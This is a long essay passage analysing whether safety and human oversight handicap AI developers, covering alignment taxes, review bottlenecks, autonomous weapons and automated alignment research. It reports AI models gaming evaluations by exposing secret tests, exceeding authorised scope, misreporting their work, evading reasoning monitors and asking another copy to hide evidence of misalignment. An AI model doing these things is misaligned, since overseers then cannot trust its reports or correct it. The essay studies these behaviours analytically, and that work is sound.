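RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by continuing to train the model on samples of its pre-training text during RLHF. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when prompted with a few worked examples.

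| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was less effective when prompts included no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, compared with 13.1 for the RLHF model and 15.2 for the repaired model. A customer who needed this kind of work would have gotten much worse results from a model that most other customers found far better.

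How much of this was safety is also debatable. InstructGPT usually followed the user's instructions even if the result could be harmful. When researchers told the largest version to be biased, its answers scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity rating, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. OpenAI had made the model more obedient and truthful, which are both parts of control, but had put hardly any limits on what a user could do with it.

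### Larger models, smaller taxes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons to train a model to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. In one, people asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to get the model to help with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that the researchers could train against it.

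The researchers then ran RLHF on models of different sizes and averaged their results on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The small models got worse, which Bai and colleagues called severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before RLHF on questions without worked examples, and equally well on questions with them. RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small models that had already specialised in Python and raised those of large ones, although nobody had asked the raters to look at code.

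This matches the earlier result in which a friendly preface confused small models but helped the two largest at programming. Askell and colleagues also found that the safety benefit grew with model size. Without the preface, larger models wrote more toxic text. When the prompt was toxic, the preface reduced toxicity most in the largest models. Models given the preface often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the preface's fourteen conversations showed an assistant refusing anything. A larger model is presumably better at inferring what sort of character it should play.

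These results are encouraging for careful developers, but the gains were modest and a competitor could get them in other ways. The large models improved only on questions without worked examples, which suggests that RLHF mainly helped them work out what a question required. Bai and colleagues found that giving the raw programming model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. They also used 52-billion-parameter models to collect human feedback, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones.

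Bai and colleagues concluded that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. That is convincing if the alternative is a raw model, but a less constrained rival would more likely keep the training that makes a model helpful and drop the training that makes it refuse. Bai and colleagues did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true.

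The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected large reward models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for the largest. Large size doesn't guarantee a small loss, though, since the model that lost about half its reasoning score in *Safety Tax* had 32 billion parameters.

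### Why users pay for some safety

The common explanation for these gains is that people want a system that does what they ask. A model that ignores instructions, invents facts or hides its failures is both unsafe and a bad product, so a developer who fixes these problems can charge more.

In an invented example, a company gives an AI agent 100 jobs, each worth £100 if done properly. A failure that nobody notices costs £300 to put right later. Agent A completes 80 jobs and reports that it couldn't do the other 20, so it is worth £8,000. Agent B completes 85 but reports that it has finished all 100. It earns £8,500 and causes £4,500 of damage, so it is worth £4,000. If the company checks all of B's jobs at £20 each, B is worth £6,500, which is still less than A even though B is more capable.

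In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests used to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

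The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what METR does with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

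A customer would get something much closer to 11.3 hours than to 270, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers isn't what the customer asked for. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model could do, because cheating runs count as failures and the model could probably have done some of those tasks without cheating. Training that stopped the cheating might therefore raise the number of tasks the model completes honestly. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

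### A model that pushed too hard

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. It could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

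GPT-6.1 Astra also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do and on describing its work to the user.

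Paying customers would mind these defects. A company that asks an agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to reorganise the server and then misreport what it did. To that extent, the shelving supports the idea that safety is part of the product. But OpenAI shelved the model before any customer could reject it, at a time when OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had earlier broken into outside systems. The decision shows what OpenAI was willing to sell that autumn, which may differ from what customers would have bought.

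The same episode also shows a drawback of control. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* lists this among the gains that were not enough to save the release. Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," and told the *Journal* that it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. An agent learns persistence by getting past obstacles, some of which are there on purpose.

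Customers want both persistence and restraint, in proportions that depend on the job. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests that developers instruct the next model, GPT-6.2, to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working and state what it assumed. The instructions also tell it to ask before doing anything irreversible or destructive, and otherwise only when it is stuck, when the scope changes a lot or when a decision belongs to the user.

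Customers with no interest in AI safety would probably choose much the same rules, because the rules protect their files. But the rules leave most of the agent's work unchecked while it is in progress. An agent with aims of its own could pursue them in small, reversible steps without breaking the rules, so someone worried about such an agent would want more checks.

The relation between capability and control has also varied from one OpenAI model to the next. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in early September, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its authorised scope more reliably. GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed, was more capable but less restrained. This sequence suggests that safety and usefulness have no fixed relation. Whether they rise together seems to depend on what each round of training happens to reward.

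### Defects that buyers cannot see

Suppose the company with the two agents doesn't discover Agent B's failures for a year. It sees 100 finished jobs from B and 80 from A, so it buys B. Customers can reward honesty only if they find out about lies, which takes longer for some lies than others. They notice within minutes if code doesn't run, but they may not notice a subtle security hole for years.

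OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after abandoning GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said that the model followed users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Customers can check the slides within an hour of buying access.

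OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Honest reporting was one of the points on which GPT-6.1 had failed, so OpenAI evidently didn't require the new model to improve on GPT-6 Astra in every respect before releasing it. A missing obstacle is hard for customers to spot because the report looks tidier without it.

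The developer's own tests may also miss hidden defects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz also quotes the card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

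METR had raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because OpenAI had noticed the incidents and shared them. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR could become more concerned if future models show many fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

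Customers will pay for an agent that stops when they press the stop button, and they can test that in a minute. But they can't test whether it would still stop if it had the means to refuse and a strong reason to do so, as a superintelligence might. Customers would therefore give the same reviews to, and pay the same price for, a corrigible system and one that only behaves that way while humans can still control it. If the second were cheaper to train, the market would favour it.

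### Limits that protect other people

Customers may not pay for safety because defects are hidden or because the harm falls on somebody else. Leike's example of DALL·E 2, which people used less than image generators with fewer restrictions, fits the second explanation. OpenAI's limits made the product harder to use for some legitimate purposes, so it was a worse image generator for those customers. The limits mostly protected people who weren't customers, such as someone whose face might appear in a fake photograph.

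OpenAI's safety training made a small language model more popular than a much larger one, but the company's restrictions on DALL·E 2 may have lost it the market in images. These cases are consistent because InstructGPT's training served users, while DALL·E 2's limits often kept them from getting what they wanted. Leike wrote that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't take content restrictions into account, and that these may impose a further tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

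His caveat that the products differed in other ways is important. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a competitor, published its weights, so people could run and modify it on their own computers. Many users may have chosen it because it was free and adaptable, and would have done so even if it had been as strict as DALL·E 2. But publishing the weights also gives up control, because the developer can no longer correct or withdraw the model, or stop users from removing its filters. So the example may still show an advantage for the less constrained competitor, though the constraint that mattered may not have been the content filter.

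### Do careful developers lead?

If safety were good for business, the most careful developers might also have the most capable models, and at first sight they do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade the leading developers on safety. In its summer 2025 index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI received Ds and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. The top three also made some of the strongest models. In November 2026 Bloomberg still described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leading AI start-ups.

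A ranking like this one is weak evidence that care causes success, because money can explain both. A company with tens of billions of dollars can hire the best researchers and also a large safety team, while a smaller one may have to choose. By November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The ranking therefore gives only weak support to the "race to the top" that some people in the industry hope for, in which careful developers set standards that their rivals have to match.

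Building a more capable model can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, where its own rules require the strictest protections, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A developer with a weaker model has less to guard against and would have fewer safeguards to show an assessor.

The grades also depend on what outsiders can see. A company that monitors its agents, reports their misbehaviour and lets METR examine them gives assessors a lot to reward, but its reports also make its models look worse than those of a company that never checks. Outside examination has limits too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its report and block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the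 public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Seven companies are too few to separate these explanations. The best grade was only a C+, and none of the seven had accepted anything like the degree of control that people propose for superintelligence, so we can't tell from their success whether a developer could accept that much control and still lead. The index also covers only leading developers, so it leaves out any company that spent so much on safety that it never became one.

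## What does it cost to keep humans in the loop?

People read, think and decide at about the same speed however capable an AI is. Requiring them to approve its work therefore limits how fast the work can go, which is a different kind of disadvantage from a lower test score.

Suppose the two software companies in the opening example switch to a model that takes one minute per job instead of ten. The company without approvals goes from six jobs an hour to sixty. The cautious company still needs fifty minutes to approve each job, so it goes from one job an hour to about 1.2.

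### The speed limit

Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if some of its steps must run one after another. When humans check an AI's work, their checks are the slow steps.

Take a project that would last a year if people did all of it. Suppose they must still do a share h at their own pace, which takes h years. AI does the rest k times faster, which takes (1 − h)/k years. If the two kinds of work can't overlap, the project takes h + (1 − h)/k years, so

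speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

If people must do 5% of a project that would take them a year on their own, and an AI does the rest ten times as fast as they would, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 years, a speed-up of 6.9. A rival that leaves everything to the same AI gets a speed-up of 10. With an AI a hundred times as fast as people, the speed-ups are about 17 and 100. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up with people involved can't exceed 1 divided by their share of the work, which is 20 here.

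| Speed of the AI compared with people | Rival with no human share | Human share of 5% | Human share of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 times | 100 | 16.8 | 66.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 19.6 | 167 |

Dividing the rival's speed-up by the careful actor's gives the gap between them:

gap = 1 + h × (k − 1)

If the careful actor leaves 5% of the work to humans, its rival is 1.45 times as fast when AI works ten times as fast as people, and almost six times as fast when AI works a hundred times as fast as people. To keep the gap at 1.45 with the faster AI, the careful actor would have to cut the human share to about 0.45%. The gap widens only if the human share shrinks more slowly than the AI speeds up.

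The formula exaggerates the gap if the rival has bottlenecks of its own. Suppose 20% of the project consists of experiments that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast as people. The rival then finishes 4.8 times as fast as people would, and a careful actor who has the same experiments and leaves 5% of the project to humans finishes 3.9 times as fast. The rival is 1.24 times as fast as the careful actor, instead of almost six times.

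Overlapping work can also hide the delay from human checking. If the AI works on other parts of the project while people check, the project takes as long as the slower of the two, so a 5% human share adds no time until the AI is 19 times as fast as people. Beyond that point, checking caps the overall speedup at 20 times unless the careful actor hires more people to share it. The AI also builds on unapproved work, and must redo some of it when a reviewer objects.

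### Ways to shrink the human share

People can check only a sample of the AI's work. If they check a tenth as much as before, the human share falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the speed-up from an AI that works a hundred times faster rises from 17 to 67. The loss of safety depends on the kind of misbehaviour. If reviewers inspect a random 2% of an AI's actions, the chance of seeing at least one of n bad actions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87% for a hundred bad actions and 2% for one. Sampling therefore works well against a recurring fault, such as careless test reports, but gives little protection against a single irreversible act, which is what people fear most from a superintelligence.

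Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest changes. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the US Department of Defense now requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. But someone must decide in advance which functions are critical.

A third option is for people to approve goals instead of steps. If setting a task and judging the result takes half an hour, that is about 6% of the time a person would need to do an eight-hour task, but only 0.3% for a 160-hour task. The share falls as tasks get longer, even if people read no faster. These figures are optimistic because a month's work usually takes longer to judge than a day's. People also don't see what the agent does between setting the task and judging the result.

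Finally, people can hand the checking to other AI systems, which speed up along with the models they check. One company has already done this on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this mid-sized software business, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

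By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of human reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the growth in volume, the number that no human reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

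The remaining human checks also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on around three a month, but approved twice as many without comment. One would expect this if each person has a fixed amount of attention to give. Some of those silent approvals may reflect the approval fatigue that Mitchell and her colleagues describe.

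Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects that surface later. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

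The company got past the limit on its speed mostly by giving up human review. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company lost little control if the automated reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, but if they miss the same mistakes as the models that write the code, it lost control in a way that wouldn't appear in its own figures. Any competitor that kept full human review would have had to hire many more reviewers or produce less.

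### Waiting periods

Some rules impose a delay that doesn't depend on the amount of work, such as a fixed wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If a development cycle takes T days and the wait lasts W days, the cycle becomes 1 + W/T times as long.

A 60-day wait lengthens a 180-day cycle by a third, to 240 days, but triples a 30-day cycle to 90. Over two years, the slower developer finishes three models instead of four, and the faster one finishes eight instead of 24. Even a 14-day wait, as in one Anthropic rule, would add 8% to the longer cycle and 47% to the shorter one. Some legal proposals call for 60 to 90 days, and 90 days would make a 30-day cycle four times as long.

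These figures are for a developer that does nothing else while it waits. If it can start on the next model in the meantime, a wait before release delays every release by 60 days but doesn't make releases less frequent. The lag stays at 60 days, though it matters more when progress is fast.

A delay before a developer may use a new model internally matters more if each model does much of the work of building the next. The developer then can't overlap development cycles, because the next cycle needs the model that is still being held back. A rule that delays the developer's own researchers could therefore affect a race very differently from one that delays customers by the same number of days.

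A regulator could set the wait as a fraction of the cycle, or end it when certain tests are complete. Either rule would keep the wait from taking up a larger share of the cycle as cycles shorten. But some tests take a fixed amount of time, such as watching for a fault that appears only after weeks of use. If AI shortens development but not testing, the tests would determine how long the wait lasts.

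### Do people still improve the result?

These calculations count the human share of the work only as delay. If people improve the work, a rival that removes them gets worse results faster and may not gain much.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed over 100 experiments. On average, humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI was better.

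Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would be worse than about 64% of the better performer's results.

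Adding a person did not always worsen the AI's performance. In some of the experiments the person was the better performer, so the combination fell short of the person rather than the AI. The results also varied enormously between studies. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, than when they did it together. This is only an association, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

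Vaccaro and colleagues worked as a careful actor might when people can't check everything. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, from a different model family, audited more of the work. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small and that models from different families may still make similar errors. Their finding about whether people add value therefore depends partly on AI work that people checked only lightly.

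After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which players could consult computers. In an open online tournament in 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters using computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers mattered more than the strength of either the player or the machine. For some years, people cited the result as evidence that humans and machines would always do better together than either would alone.

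Chess programs then became so strong that a player who overrode them was more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, almost every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. People still choose openings and decide where the computer should search longer, but that rarely changes the result. A skilled human partner clearly improved the machine's play for perhaps one or two decades.

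AI research is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Nobody could read everything those agents did as they did it. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A developer that had stopped intervening would presumably have completed fewer of them.

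The figure has limits. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a change of plan. The figure also measures help with the work more than protection against misbehaviour. Even a question with a short answer can delay the work a lot if the agent sits idle until the researcher notices it.

OpenAI expects its research to follow the pattern in the speed-limit formula, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. It wrote that computing power also limits progress. People still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. So far, people contribute most by choosing what to do, and an actor that removed them from that role would avoid some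 delay but lose their judgement.

Chess and most of the experiments have an agreed measure of success, such as winning or a correct answer. Oversight of a powerful AI is partly meant to decide what counts as success, and to stop the system if it is pursuing something else. So a person may be worth keeping in the loop even if they make the average answer slightly worse. But everyone who would suffer from a loss of control benefits from that person's oversight, while the actor who keeps them there bears the delay.

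### When waiting can be fatal

The case for removing human approval is strongest for weapons, because a slow decision can mean losing the weapon, the battle or the operator's life. Suppose a gun detects ten attack drones 1.5 kilometres away, flying towards it at 50 metres a second, so they will arrive in 30 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each target, the gun can fire at only three. If the operator instead approves in advance firing at any drone that enters the area in the next hour, the gun can fire at all ten, but nobody checks first whether a drone is friendly.

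American doctrine leaves room for both arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons distinguishes three degrees of human control:

- A semi-autonomous weapon, with a "human in the loop", attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- A supervised weapon, with a "human on the loop", can select targets itself, but an operator can watch and halt it.
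- A fully autonomous weapon, with the "human out of the loop", selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

The directive bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon without manually controlling each shot, much as a manager might approve a goal but not each step. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in case of "urgent military need".

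The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyberspace capabilities. Software attacks can unfold much faster than any drone flies, so the directive's requirement for human judgement is missing in one of the areas where it would slow operations the most.

The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That makes US doctrine depend on what rivals do, even though it already allows a good deal of autonomy.

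The war in Ukraine is the best-documented test of that pressure, and the main difficulty there has been communication. If the radio link fails, a weapon that needs human approval to attack can't get it and is useless. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible, and reportedly uses AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

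Ukraine used a more limited kind of autonomy in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. If the drones then lost the signal, they could still adjust their course, pick out targets within the group by computer vision, and detonate on impact.

Neither case shows that weapons without human control win. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and a drone that can choose its own targets may still choose them badly. Just Security also describes weapons whose makers or users keep more human control than the technology requires. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator still decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

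Armies have their own reasons to keep humans in the loop. An autonomous weapon can react badly to surroundings its designers didn't foresee, be hacked or attack the wrong people. Some human control is therefore worth the lost speed, since a commander doesn't want a faster drone that hits friendly troops. But that reason weakens as the technology becomes more reliable, and jamming, which can cut a drone off from its operator, remains a reason to remove the human.

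In 2026 the American government pushed to move faster. In a memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive. At the end of September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach its first operational stage by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Meanwhile, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

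Much of the delay that officials want to cut comes long before anyone fires. In September Hegseth told commanders in a memo on counter-drone weapons to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, and said that legal reviews should take no more than ten days. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo didn't change the rules on using the weapons in operations. The operator still decides whether to fire, but a shorter review before a weapon enters service gives people less time to find out how it behaves.

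The people meant to do that checking are also scarce. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

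## Does the handicap grow as systems become more capable?

The second premise of the competition argument is that the handicap from control lasts or grows as AI improves. The part that comes from human approval grows unless people check a smaller share of the AI's work. Other parts don't depend on human speed, and there are good arguments that some of these shrink as AI becomes more capable and that others grow.

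### A tax that shrinks with size

Young makes the most exact argument that the handicap shrinks as models grow. It defines the alignment tax as a squared overlap and uses that definition to predict the tax in larger models. Young assumes that a model represents safe behaviour as one direction in the space of its internal activity and each ability as another. The space has d dimensions, where d is the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes on for every token. Safety training pushes the activity along the safety direction and changes any ability whose direction isn't at right angles to it.

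Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let C be the space that all the ability directions span. P_C v is the part of v that lies inside C, and the tax rate is

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

When the tax rate τ is 0, the safety direction is at right angles to every ability, so training can make the model safer without altering any of them. When τ is 1, any change that makes the model safer also alters some ability. If training can shift the model's activity by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is B × √(1 − τ). That is 93% of the gain available to a developer who ignores abilities when τ is 0.14, 71% when it is 0.5, and 32% when it is 0.9.

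Some of the overlap comes from the subject matter. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a sense of what the reader believes and which emotions will move them, so Young expects the two to share directions in a model of any size. The rest is accidental. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features can't all be at right angles to each other. Two directions picked at random in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. If m′ abilities have nothing to do with safety, their accidental overlaps add up to about m′/d, and

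τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the fixed part that comes from the subject matter. Take a fixed part of 0.04 and 500 unrelated abilities. At a width of 5,000 the tax rate is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. At a width of 50,000 it is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and no further widening can bring it below 0.04.

The example assumes that the wider model has no more abilities than the narrow one, which is hard to believe. If the number of layers stays the same, a model ten times as wide has about a hundred times as many parameters, and developers build such models because they can do more things. The result depends on how fast the number of unrelated abilities grows:

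| Growth in unrelated abilities | Number at width 50,000 | Tax rate at width 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.05 |
| With the square root of the width | about 1,580 | 0.07 |
| In proportion to the width | 5,000 | 0.14 |

In Young's analysis, the tax falls towards its fixed part as long as abilities grow more slowly than width. If abilities grow in proportion to width, making the model larger doesn't reduce the tax. There is no agreed way to count a model's abilities, so we can't yet tell from the theory which case describes real models.

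Young lists other limits. Real models learn structured arrangements of features rather than random ones, so the accidental part may not fall as 1/d. The analysis covers small changes to a model and average behaviour, while an attacker looks for the worst case. It also assumes that someone has already found the direction for safety, and moving a model in the wrong direction doesn't help, even if it loses little capability. The repairs that kept reasoning scores high in small models fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence, because they would fit any theory in which the conflict between safety and capability can range from none to full.

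Above all, the theory covers only the tax from training a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It leaves out time spent on human review, such as the fifty minutes an engineer takes to read a change. A developer could have a tax rate of zero in Young's sense and still fall far behind because its systems have to wait for permission.

### Alignment work that gets cheaper

The cost of making a model safe may also shrink relative to the cost of building it. As Leike pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, most alignment work doesn't depend on a model's size. Work that costs $10 million would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Leike thought developers would still spend more on aligning larger models, because the larger budget justifies it.

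He also described two ways this could continue. If researchers find a method that works at every level of capability, they need to discover it only once. If each generation needs new work instead, AI systems could do it, and a developer could afford it even at the 1,000% tax in his example. At that rate, the work cost 11% as much as developing the model. But he warned that the taxes could compound across generations. If the next aligned system needed eleven times as much computation again, the same work would cost 121% as much as developing the model.

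In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can already do such work. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, had another AI system check its code, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks so that failing any one made the whole score zero.

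The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and the researchers threw out methods that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Even so, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

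For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers tackled. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%, though the best one came much closer. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their ideas and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had one try. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to let agents search for methods and people refine them.

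An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person earns in an eight-hour day. The $960 leaves out the cost of the processors used for training.

Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is the most relevant to whether the handicap grows, because a developer that can use its current model to align the next one doesn't need its human researchers to keep up. But the two models are fairly close in ability, and people and a superintelligence would be much further apart.

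Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from tasks such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisor, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. Even with benchmarks, agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or concealing a step that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of this because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it doesn't assume that later models will. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

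If these results hold up, alignment work on measurable faults will take very little human effort. The remaining effort would go to faults that nobody can measure, which may be a larger share of the problem in more capable systems.

### When the machine is the better judge
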